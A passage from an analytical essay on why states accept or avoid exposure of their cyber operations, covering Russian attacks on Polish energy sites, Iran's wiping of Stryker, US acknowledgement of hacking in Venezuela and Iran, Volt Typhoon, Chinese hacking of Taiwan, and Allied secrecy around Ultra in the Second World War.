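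ESET attributed the wiper to Sandworm with medium confidence, based on the wiper's design, the way the hackers distributed it and Sandworm's long interest in energy companies. *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, reaches a similar conclusion with moderate confidence, naming a group called Electrum that overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska thought the resemblance between the wipers was too general to settle the matter, and it could not tell whether Sandworm had taken part.

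Both could be partly right. ESET attributes only the wiping to Sandworm and suggests that another group may have broken in first, as UAC-0099 did at the Ukrainian grain company. However, CERT Polska found that the hackers used the FSB-linked servers to deploy the wiper as well as to break in, so a clean handover looks less likely. Methods are also easier to copy than a network of hijacked routers. On 13 July 2026 Britain and the EU formally blamed Centre 16, perhaps partly on the basis of secret intelligence.

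Russia accepted more exposure in Poland in December 2025 than it had before, but what changed depends on which unit carried out the attack. If it was Centre 16, a unit that had only spied, even during the first years of the war, has started to destroy things. If it was Sandworm, an already destructive unit has become less careful to hide its attacks in Poland. ESET notes that Sandworm had previously either spied there quietly or disguised its attacks. In October 2022, for example, it attacked logistics companies in Ukraine and Poland with malware called Prestige, which it passed off as criminal ransomware. The hackers used no such disguise in December 2025.

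### Why almost four years into the war?

Western sanctions on Russia were already heavy by the spring of 2022, so Russia having less to lose from exposure can't by itself explain an attack at the end of 2025. Russia did not leave Poland alone in the meantime, as the Prestige attack shows. Physical sabotage was also growing. *Why Russia Could Escalate Hybrid Warfare Against Europe* (Beznosiuk and Benson, 2026) cites Western intelligence reports that Russian sabotage operations across Europe increased fourfold in 2024 compared with previous years. The energy attack looks more like another step in a gradual escalation than a sudden loss of restraint.

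Beznosiuk and Benson think economic strain and battlefield losses are pushing Russia towards cheap ways of putting pressure on the countries that support Ukraine. Semafor quotes Chelsea Cederbaum, a former CIA analyst, who thinks Moscow may be using the attack in Poland to test NATO's cohesion. On these views, Russia gains more from such attacks as it runs out of other options.

RUSI's *Russia is Losing* (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that Europe has done little to punish Russia. It notes that no Russian officials had faced consequences for explosions at arms factories, cut cables in the Baltic or a parcel bomb campaign. Maksym Beznosiuk co-wrote both this commentary and the 2026 one, so neither independently supports the other. Both also argue for a tougher European response, and neither draws on evidence from inside the Russian government. The earlier one predicted sabotage of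 arms factories and supply routes to Ukraine, which are quite different targets from Polish heating.

The choice of day is easier to explain. Losing heat or power does the most harm in a cold snap, and fewer staff are on duty during a holiday period. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiper Attack on Polish Power Grid Linked to Russia's Sandworm*, ESET's Robert Lipovsky suggested that the day may also have been chosen because it came ten years after Sandworm's first power cut in Ukraine. That would make the attack partly a signal, but an anniversary is weak evidence of a government's intent.

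It is harder to explain why the hackers gave up so much access for so little. Security experts had long feared that Centre 16 was saving such access for a serious conflict with the West, when it would be far more useful than it was on 29 December. The hackers may have expected to do more damage than they did. Dragos thinks they could have affected operations if they had known each site better.

They may also have expected to replace the access easily, which would have given them little reason to save it. CERT Polska found that companies in the industry often reuse the same passwords at several sites, and that the flaw in the private mobile network was common across Poland. Outsiders also can't see what Centre 16 held back elsewhere.

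### The price Russia paid

Seventeen days after the attack, Tusk blamed groups directly linked to Russian services. Britain and the EU took more than six months to make a formal accusation, compared with 75 days after the Viasat attack. They also imposed sanctions, which The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* describes as their first coordinated cyber sanctions.

The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* lists 24 people and companies, adding less than 1% to the more than 3,400 targets Britain had already sanctioned over the war. It describes GRU commanders, criminals behind password-stealing software and staff of a pro-Kremlin blog, but no one from Centre 16. The EU sanctioned nine people and four entities. WSLS's *EU targets Russian intelligence officers* (2026) reports that the EU's measures focused on Centre 16, whereas the EU's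 own statement, EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, mentions GRU officers, criminals, self-described activists and private companies.

Russia has denied involvement. Putin called European accusations of sabotage and hacking baseless the month before the sanctions. Denial may be more useful against Poland than against Ukraine, because NATO governments have to agree on how to respond. Beznosiuk and Benson warn that disputes over who is responsible could make the alliance hesitate. No persona is known to have claimed the attack on Poland, whereas Sandworm's personas in Ukraine have claimed even attacks that failed.

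### Iran and the wiping of Stryker

The United States and Israel began a large bombing campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 11 March hackers wiped computers and phones at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment with 56,000 employees. Handala, a persona that had posed since 2023 as a group of pro-Palestinian activists, claimed the attack and said it was retaliating for the deaths of children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

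The attackers seem to have needed no special malware. According to reports collected by the security company SOCRadar, they took over an administrator's account, created a new account with full control, and sent the ordinary wipe command in Microsoft Intune, a service that companies use to manage employees' devices. This would resemble the Viasat attack, which also misused the victim's own management system. Stryker has not confirmed this sequence.

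Handala said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. A source familiar with the investigation told the news site BleepingComputer that nearly 80,000 devices were wiped, all within three hours. The lower number is more credible, but its source is unnamed, and Stryker has confirmed only that a cyber incident disrupted its operations.

Handala deliberately exaggerates its hacks. *Influence Operations Disguised as Cyber Operations*, a paper from the Israeli security think tank JISS, gives the example of a supposed leak of details about 50 Israeli pilots. A researcher found that the data was old, came from a job-search website and did not necessarily concern pilots. But Handala often shows some proof of real access, which makes its exaggerated claims easier to believe.

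On 19 March the Justice Department announced that it had seized four website addresses used by Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, including Handala's. Officials said the ministry had used Handala's site to claim a destructive attack on an American medical technology company that month, according to a copy of the announcement in MCAC's *Justice Department Disrupts Iranian Cyber Enabled Psychological Operations* (2026). The site was working again a day later, according to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026). JISS thinks the seizure mattered more as a formal accusation than as a way of stopping the hackers.

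Klepper (2026), in *Shaky ceasefire unlikely to stop cyberattacks from Iran-linked hackers for long*, an Associated Press report from April, describes Handala as a network that operates independently of Tehran. The American finding that it is part of the state deserves more weight because it rests on an investigation and an affidavit. Handala's behaviour also fits that finding. When the United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire, the group said it would postpone attacks on American targets but continue attacking Israel. Independent activists could have made the same choice, but it also suited a government that was negotiating with Washington.

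Iran therefore accepted that the attack would be detected and connected to Tehran. JISS says Iran has gradually been giving up the plausible deniability that such personas once provided, because visibility makes the attacks more frightening. It dates the change to the past year, which includes the June 2025 war with Israel. The ministry still used a persona instead of claiming the attack in its own name.

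The war may have mattered less than the pattern suggests. Iranian hackers destroyed data at Saudi Aramco in 2012 and at Albanian government offices in 2022, when Iran was not at war with either country. The war probably did affect the choice of victim. The United States was already bombing Iran, so seizing websites could add little pressure. Handala also prefers simple methods and quick gains, which makes it sensible to use its access early. Check Point, an Israeli security company, found that the group relies mainly on stolen passwords, which stop working as soon as the victim changes them.

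### Iran's quieter hackers

Handala has drawn much more attention than Iran's professional hacking groups. But in AFP's *'Digital fog of war' around Iranian cyberattacks* (2026), Adam Burgher of ESET counts around ten active Iranian groups and says Handala is not nearly as active as the professional ones. *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield* (Williams, 2026) describes one of these, Seedworm, which got into the networks of an American bank, an airport and the Israeli branch of an American software company that supplies the defence industry. Security companies discovered these espionage operations, which involved no wiper and no public claim.

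This resembles the division in Russia, where Sandworm was loud while the FSB and SVR mostly kept spying. But Iran may not have chosen to stay quiet. Nikita Shah argues in CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* that air strikes and Iran's own internet shutdown had probably weakened its hackers, who also had too many targets to cover. Burgher did not expect complex attacks until Iran's normal internet connection returned. Shah adds that advanced destructive tools take months to prepare.

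Caution and weakened capability would look much the same from outside. In April 2026 American agencies warned that hackers supporting Iran had broken into industrial controllers of the kind used in ports, power stations and water plants. The warning suggests that at least some of these hackers could still operate, but it doesn't show whether they were holding back.

### American credit for Caracas and Iran

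American officials went beyond tolerating discovery and took credit. On 3 January 2026 US forces raided Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said the city's lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had combined effects to clear a path for the helicopters. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* calls Trump's claim of credit unprecedented.

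Trump did not mention hacking, though, and bombs alone could explain the blackout. Hurel writes in the RUSI commentary that the raid involved jamming and graphite bombs, which short-circuit electrical equipment. Venezuela's grid was also fragile. The country got 70–80% of its electricity from one dam, and most of it lost power in 2019. Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, but most experts blamed years of neglect and a fire that destroyed transmission lines.

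The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) cites officials who say that Cyber Command cut the power and disrupted Venezuelan radar and handheld radios. The officials may be right but have published no technical evidence. Hurel thinks the United States almost certainly had access to Venezuelan networks before the raid, but that nobody outside knows whether it used that access to cause damage or only to watch. The blackout is therefore better evidence of what American leaders like to claim than of what their hackers did.

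The Record gives a more specific account of the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Officials said that Cyber Command had disrupted a military system connected to the sites, which helped to stop Iran firing missiles at American aircraft. Breaking into the fortified sites would have been harder, so the hackers attacked a single point on a connected network, such as a router or server. The officials would not say what kind of device. Caine had praised Cyber Command's support at the time, but the nature of its attack did not become public for about eight months.

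At the start of the 2026 war, Caine said that cyber and space operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensors and left it unable to "see, coordinate or respond effectively". Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, considers this level of detail new for an official acknowledgement. Williams sees an emerging American policy of publicising offensive hacking instead of concealing it. The same administration spoke openly after all three operations, so its preference for publicity may explain the change just as well as the fighting does.

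The scholar Erica Lonergan told The Record that Iran and Venezuela were ideal cases for using hacking to support a military operation, and that she would not generalise from them to a crisis with China. Both countries were much weaker than the United States, and an attacker that expects little retaliation can more safely acknowledge its hacking.

### Israel's silence

Israel fought the same war but made no comparable acknowledgement of its hacking. According to a Financial Times report that Uren describes, Israel had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and deep access to Iranian mobile phone networks. It used this access to confirm that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be at a meeting, where air strikes killed him. Another operation disrupted phones near his compound so that nobody could warn his guards.

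Shortly after the bombing began, BadeSaba, a prayer-time app with more than 5 million downloads, sent its users messages urging them to resist the government. Some sources attribute the messages to Israel, but no official has confirmed it. Uren suspects that whoever hacked the app did so mainly to collect information about its users, including their locations. The messages revealed to Iran that someone else controlled the app, so they probably ended a useful source of intelligence.

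The timing makes sense if the intelligence source was about to lose its value anyway. Israeli sources told the Financial Times that cameras and phone data are less useful once bombs fall, because people abandon their routines and go to bunkers. Iran also shut down the internet nationwide about four hours after the attacks began. Uren doubts that the hacking was the only reason, since Iran often does this during unrest. But an attacker that expected a shutdown had good reason to use its access in the first few hours, even if it cared about being caught.

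### Why acknowledgement is different from tolerance

Russia's hackers wanted to damage Polish energy sites despite the risk that Poland would find out. But publicity was a benefit for the American leaders who spoke about Caracas and Iran, since it may frighten other enemies or please voters at home. At a Senate hearing about the American operations, Senator Mike Rounds suggested that more openness would help the military recruit.

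Caine told Iran who had attacked it but not which device the hackers had used, so Cyber Command may have kept some of its tools and access. Russia's attack on Poland, by contrast, revealed a great deal about how the hackers worked, and CERT Polska published the details within five weeks, but Russia kept denying responsibility.

An attacker has to decide whether to risk discovery before it knows if the attack will work, but it can wait for the result before claiming credit. Caine praised operations that had succeeded. If Cyber Command had tried to black out Caracas and failed, nobody would have had much reason to mention it, so the acknowledged operations overrepresent successes.

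Speaking still carries some risk. Hurel points out that adversaries learn from disclosed tactics, and that Cyber Command itself stayed silent about Caracas while Trump and Caine spoke.

### Enemies, allies of enemies and bystanders

| Operation | Victim's position | Exposure accepted | What the state kept hidden | Known price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia against Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Ally of the enemy | Detection | Its own role | Lost access; a few more sanctions |
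| Iran against Stryker, March 2026 | Company in an enemy state | Detection, and attribution through a thin persona | Formal responsibility | Seized websites, one of them back in a day |
| United States in the Caracas raid, January 2026 | Enemy | Partial acknowledgement | Whether hacking caused the blackout | None visible |
| United States against Iran, February 2026 | Enemy | Acknowledgement | Targets and methods | None visible |
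| Israel (alleged) against the BadeSaba app, February 2026 | Enemy | Detection | Its own role | Probably lost access |

Iran and the United States were most open about attacks on countries they were fighting, where exposure added little to the consequences of the war. Israel's silence shows that a state may prefer to say nothing even then. Compared with its attacks on Ukraine, Russia took more care to hide its identity in Poland, which had more ways left to respond. Fear of provoking an ally of Ukraine led Russia to conceal its role but did not stop the attack.

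There is much less evidence about bystanders. Sweden has blamed a pro-Russian group with links to Russian intelligence for an attack on a heating plant in 2025, and Norway, Denmark and Latvia have given similar warnings. All four are NATO members that support Ukraine, so they are also allies of Russia's enemy. Handala claimed attacks in Jordan on the first day of the 2026 war, but many of its claims cannot be verified.

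The clearest case happened outside a war. In 2022 Iranian hackers destroyed data on Albanian government networks because Albania was hosting an Iranian opposition group, and Albania responded by breaking off diplomatic relations with Iran. The United States and Israel could not impose that penalty in March 2026 because neither had diplomatic relations with Iran by then.

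## Acute crisis before any war begins

A state at war with its victim often has little to fear from being caught hacking, but in an acute crisis, being caught might cause the war. An acute crisis is a high-stakes confrontation in which leaders have days or weeks to decide, and war is a real possibility but has not begun. Russia and Ukraine were in one in the weeks before 24 February 2022. China's long-running pressure on Taiwan is not an acute crisis by itself, because neither side faces a deadline. China's hacking of Taiwan and the United States is therefore only indirect evidence of what it would do in a crisis.

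### Why a crisis pulls both ways

A crisis gives a state two reasons to accept a higher risk of being caught hacking. Hacking can bring larger gains, since the other government's plans, or perhaps the weights of its best AI model, may be worth far more than in normal times. The state may also soon lose its access, because a government that fears war checks its networks more closely.

But discovery is also more dangerous. The victim may mistake an intrusion for the start of an attack and strike back. If the state is secretly planning to attack, discovery may warn the victim. It may also bring in a third state. If Washington had not yet decided whether to defend Taiwan, a Chinese cyberattack on American ports could persuade it to do so.

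In the Axelrod–Iliev model, these dangers raise c, the expected loss from exposure, and a temporary rise in c makes an attacker wait for higher stakes. The size of the rise depends on how likely war already is. The part that comes from the risk of provoking a war equals the chance of discovery, times the increase in the probability of war that discovery would cause, times the loss from war.

Suppose a war would cost a state 100 and an operation has a 50% chance of discovery. If discovery would raise the probability of war from 20% to 40%, the added cost is 10. If the state thinks war is already 95% likely, discovery can raise the probability by at most 5 points, so the added cost is at most 2.5. (These numbers are only illustrations.)

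A state that hopes to avoid war has good reason to be careful about getting caught, even when the stakes are high. A state that expects war anyway has less reason to fear provoking it, but may still need secrecy to keep its attack a surprise. That need ends when it strikes, so it should hide its hacking until the last hours and then stop hiding it, as the Viasat attackers did.

### Do deniable attacks keep a crisis under control?

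A state that wants to put pressure on a rival without starting a war may choose hacking because it can deny responsibility. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) concluded that hacking during a crisis had so far steered leaders away from military force, because it let great powers send signals without using their armed forces. A later book chapter, *Deescalation pathways and disruptive technology*, agrees that conflict between hackers does not usually escalate, drawing partly on survey experiments about military crises.

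Denial may help keep the peace by giving leaders room to back down. A victim that retaliates over a disputed accusation can also look like the aggressor. On this view, a state in a crisis can tolerate detection as long as it can still deny its role.

The opposing argument is that deniable attacks force the victim to escalate. They take few resources, so responding in kind does little to discourage the next one. If the attacker used a proxy, an armed group that acts on its behalf, hitting the proxy does little harm to the state behind it. A victim that wants to deter further attacks may feel it has to retaliate more severely.

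In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) tested these arguments on 735 cadets at the US Military Academy. Each cadet read one of six versions of a story about an attack on American forces in Somalia that killed or injured four US soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attack was either an armed attack or a cyberattack, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor.

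The cadets then chose one of eight responses. They could use armed force, hacking or sanctions against either a state or the insurgents, denounce the attack, or do nothing. Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it answered hacking with armed force or answered an insurgent attack by targeting the state behind the insurgents.

| Attack in the story | Cadets who chose to escalate |
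|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 40.7% |
| Armed attack | 5.0% |
| Attack by insurgents | 27.5% |
| Attack by the Iranian army | 13.5% |

Cadets were much more likely to escalate after attacks that were easier to deny, but their responses were milder. When they read about an attack by the Iranian army, 27% wanted an armed attack on Iran. When they read about an attack by insurgents that Iran sponsored, only 7% did, although 71% of that group thought the insurgents had strong ties to Iran. Support for an armed attack on a state was also about 8 percentage points lower after a cyberattack than after an armed attack.

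Part of the difference in escalation comes from the list of responses cadets could choose from. A cadet who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not escalate, because the list had nothing more severe on it. To account for this, Sukin and Hedgecock calculated how often cadets would have escalated if they had chosen at random. After a cyberattack by Iran's insurgents, 43% would have escalated by chance and 54% did. After an armed attack by the same group, 29% would have escalated by chance and only 9% did. So about 14 points of the 45-point gap come from the list, and the rest reflects real preferences.

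The results don't support the idea that hacking offers a way out of an armed conflict. Only 12% of cadets responded to an armed attack with hacking, while a third responded to a cyberattack with armed force. More detailed measures suggest that responses to deniable attacks were milder mainly because cadets preferred to respond in kind.

The experiment did not test denial. Cadets who read that the Iranian army had carried out a cyberattack had no reason to doubt it, and Iran did not deny it in the story. Sukin and Hedgecock treat hacking as deniable because most people understand it poorly, which makes accusations easier to dispute. Another experimental study, *Denying the obvious*, compared open attacks with attacks that were secret in name only and found that denials reduced escalation. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon found no significant effect, so the evidence on denial is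 mixed.

Cadets are also an imperfect stand-in for national leaders. Most will become junior officers, who may choose targets in the field but don't decide whether their country goes to war. Earlier research found that cadets are more hawkish than civilians, so the share who wanted to escalate may be higher than it would be in a cabinet. Sukin and Hedgecock picked Iran partly because it is neither a great power nor nuclear-armed, which makes retaliation plausible. They expected milder responses to a stronger opponent, so the figures may not apply to China.

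The story also differs from an acute crisis because it describes one attack, with no deadline and no larger war in prospect, and very few real cyberattacks have injured soldiers. Sukin and Hedgecock mention a wargame at the US Naval War College in which serving officers were cautious about using cyberattacks because they feared retaliation. The wargame is closer to the attacker's decision than the story is, and it fits the idea that fear of retaliation restrains states before a war.

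If the cadets' preferences resemble those of real governments, a state that hacks during a crisis should expect a response, but probably not a strike on its own territory. A mild response that would be tolerable in calmer times may be enough to start a war when the two sides are already close to one.

### Volt Typhoon's hidden access

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American infrastructure, began in mid-2021. According to EuRepoC, the hackers got into communications, transport and utility companies, among other organisations, on the US mainland and in Guam, an American island in the western Pacific. In May 2023 Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The Tribune's *China privately admitted to US infrastructure cyberattacks* reports that American intelligence went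 further, linking the campaign to China's military and saying it thought the campaign was preparation for swift, destructive attacks in a future conflict.

China has to keep this kind of access secret until it uses it, and secrecy matters even more during a crisis. Water utilities hold few secrets worth stealing, so if American officials found Chinese hackers in them during a confrontation over Taiwan, they would probably conclude that China was about to attack.

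Public exposure in 2023 did not end the Volt Typhoon campaign. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports new research on a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. DiMolfetta's sources said it had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. China has lost access in other operations too. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes a campaign that ran for years through hijacked internet-connected devices before American authorities disrupted it in August.

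China therefore seems able to tolerate the United States naming its hackers, but it is still trying to avoid detection. The hackers would have had little reason to build a new hidden network if they no longer cared about being detected. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* that Chinese government hackers are using new methods to get into critical networks secretly.

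### The warning in Geneva

At a meeting with Americans in December 2024, a Chinese official reportedly tacitly admitted that China was behind the Volt Typhoon hacking campaign. China seems to have accepted more exposure in order to send a warning. Taiwan News identifies the official as Wang Lei, who held a senior post in Chinese cyber policy. According to Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, Chinese officials had previously blamed the campaign on a criminal group, and the change startled the Americans.

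Many outlets carried the story, but they all relied on one April 2025 Wall Street Journal article with unnamed sources, so their reports do not independently confirm it. Some outlets also made the admission sound firmer. WLS-AM's *China admits conducting cyberattacks against US* (2025) says a "top Chinese leader" admitted to the attacks, which goes well beyond the indirect remarks the Journal described.

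Dakota Cary, a China specialist at SentinelOne, told the Journal that an official would probably make such a remark only on instructions from the top of Xi Jinping's government. If he is right, the hint was a deliberate signal. But Cary was inferring this from how the Chinese government usually works, not from evidence of an order.

China would have lost very little by hinting deliberately. Microsoft and the allied governments had exposed the campaign 19 months earlier, and as far as the reports show, Wang did not mention any particular network. Showing off a hacking tool usually prompts the victim to fix the flaw it exploits, as War on the Rocks points out, but a vague remark about a campaign the Americans already knew about mostly avoids this problem.

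The hint also came when there was no acute crisis. During one, the same remark might lead the United States to search its networks more urgently, just when China most needed to keep its access. In that case, China would do better to warn the United States early and stay quiet once a crisis began. The meeting is therefore reasonable evidence that China will accept private attribution to deter the United States, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the days before a war.

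China's public position did not change. In January 2026 a reporter asked Peng Qing'en, a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, about a Taiwanese report on Chinese hacking. According to Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*, Peng accused Taiwan's ruling party of making up rumours and smearing the mainland.

### Does China hack Taiwan differently around drills and elections?

Taiwan's National Security Bureau, its main intelligence agency, counts attempted intrusions every day. If crises make China more willing to be caught, its behaviour might change when tension rises around military drills and elections. The bureau publishes separate counts for the government's network and for critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies, but news reports often treat them as the same.

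| Period | Government network, attacks a day | Critical infrastructure, attempts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 1.2 million | About 1.2 million |
| 2024 | 2.4 million | About 2.5 million |
| 2025 | 2.8 million (to early October) | 2.63 million |
| 2026, January to September | 2.58 million | No figure yet |

The government figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Focus Taiwan's *Daily cyberattacks on Taiwan government double in 2024* (2025) and *Government network hit by over 2.8 million cyberattacks a day* (2025). The 2025 infrastructure figure is from CyberScoop's *Taiwan blames Chinese 'cyber army'*. The three "about" figures are calculated from the growth rates the bureau reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *China intensifies Cyber-Attacks on Taiwan as Energy Sector Sees Tenfold Spike* describes the 2.63 million attempts as hitting a single organisation each day, but the bureau's yearly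 total of 960.6 million shows that the figure covers all critical infrastructure.

In October 2026 the bureau warned of a surge before the local elections on 28 November. AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026) reports 185.6 million attacks in July and 106.4 million in August. Outside those two months, attacks averaged just under 2 million a day that year. July's total exceeded the 173.28 million attacks that Taipei Times (2026) reported for the whole first quarter.

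Yet the government network has had about 8% fewer attacks per day on average in 2026 than in 2025. The July surge was not a record. According to webindia123's *China suspected of intensifying cyberwarfare against Taiwan ahead of local elections* (2026), there were about 300 million attacks in May 2025 and 200 million in November 2025, when Taiwan's vice president was visiting Europe.

The link to the elections is uncertain. The bureau said only that it could not rule out the surge being preparation for election interference, and the surge peaked four months before the vote. Easier automation could be another cause. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reports that overseas hackers used AI agents against government agencies in July, though Taiwan's digital ministry did not disclose where the attacks came from.

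The evidence on military drills is also weaker than it looks. BusinessWorld's *Chinese cyberattacks on Taiwan infrastructure averaged 2.6 million a day in 2025* reports that China sent aircraft and ships near Taiwan in 40 joint combat readiness patrols that year, and that cyberattacks rose during 23 of them. If attacks were equally likely to rise or fall on any day, they would rise during about 20 of 40 patrols by chance, and during 23 or more about one time in five. If the bureau counted only large rises, 23 would be much stronger evidence, but the reports don't include its definition of a rise.

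The patrols are also routine. China holds them three or four times a month, according to *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025), a report by Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense. They resemble an acute crisis much less than a blockade or an invasion scare would. The bureau claimed only "a certain extent of correlation" between hacking and the patrols.

Even a clear rise in volume would not show that China had become more willing to be caught. The figures count attempts, and Taiwan detects and blocks most of them, at least on the government network. The hackers lose almost nothing when an attempt fails, and they reveal no hidden access, so they can make twice as many attempts without risking anything they value.

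Better evidence of higher tolerance would be a destructive attack during a drill that gave up months of hidden access, or hackers suddenly making little effort to disguise who was responsible. The bureau's account of 2025 instead mostly describes hackers entering telecom networks to reach sensitive and backup communications, and stealing from suppliers to the chip and defence industries. Others used ransomware against hospitals and tried to sell the stolen data. Apart from the ransomware, these operations work best when nobody notices them. The published figures support a rise in volume around some political events, but give no clear sign of a rise in tolerance.

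### Expecting a war or hoping to avoid one

China's record comes from years in which it was pressuring Taiwan without going to war, so the record is mostly evidence of how a state behaves while it still hopes to get its way peacefully. The Geneva hint and the experiments on deniable attacks apply to the same situation, since both concern pressure meant to stop short of war.

Russia's behaviour in early 2022 is better evidence of how a state acts when it expects war, and Russia did not simply stay quiet until the first strike. The WhisperGate attack on Ukrainian government computers in mid-January risked putting Ukraine on its guard, but the wiper attack on Viasat's network came only on the morning of the invasion. Russia may have been protecting only the operations that depended on surprise. Alternatively, Moscow may not have finally decided on war in January and may still have been trying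 to frighten Kyiv into concessions.

China would have reason to leave Volt Typhoon's access to American utilities unused before a war over Taiwan, whether or not it expected to fight the United States. If China hoped to keep the United States out, it would hold back because an attack on the utilities could bring the United States in. If China had already decided to invade and expected to fight the United States, it would still wait until the invasion began, because an earlier attack would give away the surprise. American officials would see no attack before an invasion in either case, so they could not take its absence as a sign that China wanted peace.

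## Why sabotage and theft respond differently to war

The attacks on Viasat, Kyivstar and Stryker were all sabotage, which victims usually notice because it disrupts their systems. But a company whose files a spy has copied still has the files and may never notice the theft. We therefore can't infer from the conspicuous attacks in Ukraine whether war also makes spies more willing to be caught. Whether it does depends mostly on what they are stealing.

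### Secrets that spoil and secrets that keep

Codes, plans and live access to messages lose most of their value to a thief once the owner knows about the theft. An army that learns the enemy is reading its codes, for example, will change them. Stolen designs, software, archives and, for the most part, AI model weights stay useful after the theft is discovered, because the thief's copy keeps working whatever the owner does.

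| What the spy took | What the owner can do after finding out | What the spy still has |
|---|---|---|
| Codes and passwords | Change them | Old messages already decoded |
| Live access to messages or cameras | Close it | Whatever the spy has already copied |
| War plans | Change them, if there is time | Some idea of how the enemy thinks |
| Weapon designs | Very little | A design that still works |
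| Software | Fix flaws that the spy may find in it | A copy that still runs |
| Personal records | Warn the people concerned | Names, addresses and histories that are hard to change |

Personal records can stay useful for a long time. Chatham House (2023) reports that Russia has used private information captured before and during its operations in Ukraine "with lethal consequences for its subjects".

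The Axelrod–Iliev model can take account of this difference with one addition. Suppose a secret is worth g to a thief whom nobody notices, and the thief keeps a fraction k of that value if the owner finds out. If the chance of the owner finding out is d, the theft is worth on average:

g × [1 − d(1 − k)]

This replaces the stakes, s, in the rule for when to use a tool. In the earlier example with the die, the attacker needed stakes of 3.17 in peacetime, but only 1.17 in a single year of war when exposure cost nothing. Take a code and a weapon design that are each worth 3 to an unnoticed thief, and suppose discovery is certain. If the thief keeps 10% of the code's value, stealing it is worth 0.3, which is too little even in the war year. If the thief keeps 90% of the design's value, stealing it is worth 2.7, which is too little in peacetime but enough in the war year. War can therefore make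 open theft worthwhile for secrets that keep, while changing almost nothing for secrets that spoil. (The numbers are only illustrations.)

A thief who wants a design still has to hide until the copying is finished, because an owner who notices before then can cut the connection. After that, hiding matters much less, unless the thief also wants next year's design. As in a wiper attack, the attacker has to stay hidden at first but may not need to hide at the end.

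### Ultra: why the Allies hid in a total war

Ultra was the Allied name for intelligence from the most important enemy ciphers, including Germany's Enigma ciphers. It is evidence against the idea that war makes states careless about exposure. Britain and Germany were already bombing each other's cities, so Britain had no further penalty to fear if Germany learned about the codebreaking, but Britain still went to great lengths to hide it.

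*The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993) describes how the Allies hid their codebreaking. Hinsley had worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. The Allies knew from decoded messages which ships were carrying supplies to German and Italian forces in North Africa. Before attacking a ship, commanders had to send an aircraft or submarine to where it would see the ship, without telling the crew why. The crew then radioed a sighting report, which the enemy intercepted. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft.

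The Atlantic needed a different cover story, because there the Allies mainly used Ultra to steer convoys away from German submarines. More submarines were at sea, yet they were sighting fewer convoys, so British pilots were told to claim, if captured, that their radar could find a submerged submarine from hundreds of miles away. When the Germans held an inquiry, their cipher experts insisted that Enigma was safe, and the Germans blamed the radar.

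Hinsley thinks that if the Germans had confirmed their suspicions, they could have taken "not easy but not impossible steps" to secure their ciphers. The Allies would then have lost the intelligence they used to steer convoys around submarines. In an earlier lecture, Hinsley (1992) cites a calculation that this steering saved about 350 ships in the second half of 1941. From February to December 1942, Bletchley could not read a new version of Enigma that the submarines had adopted. When the submarines returned to the Atlantic convoy routes that autumn, Allied losses rose sharply.

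The Allies protected Ultra while still using it often. At two or three points in the war, they sank 40–60% of the ships sailing to North Africa. In the model's terms, the sighting flights raised stealth (S), the chance that the source would survive being used, enough to make even a single supply ship worth attacking.

Commanders also relaxed the rules when the stakes were very high. In July 1942, with the German general Erwin Rommel's army at El Alamein in Egypt, the authorities allowed staff in Cairo to decode one valuable set of messages to save time. Hinsley calls this a rare exception. In another account, Churchill approved an attack on five ships from Naples when there was no time to arrange a sighting. The Allies then radioed congratulations to a fictitious spy in Naples to give the Germans another explanation for the attack. This conflicts with Hinsley's statement that the Allies arranged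 a sighting of every ship, so at least one account is oversimplified.

Before the German bombing of Coventry in November 1940, Ultra had pointed to three possible targets, and the British identified the city only late on the afternoon of the raid, from German radio beams. The best-known story about protecting Ultra, that Churchill let Coventry be destroyed to keep the secret, is therefore wrong. But secrecy did limit what Britain shared with its Soviet allies. It sent them summaries and pretended that they came from German officers leaking through Switzerland. It held back more than Churchill wanted, partly because it had learned from decoded messages that the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers.

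### The atomic spies

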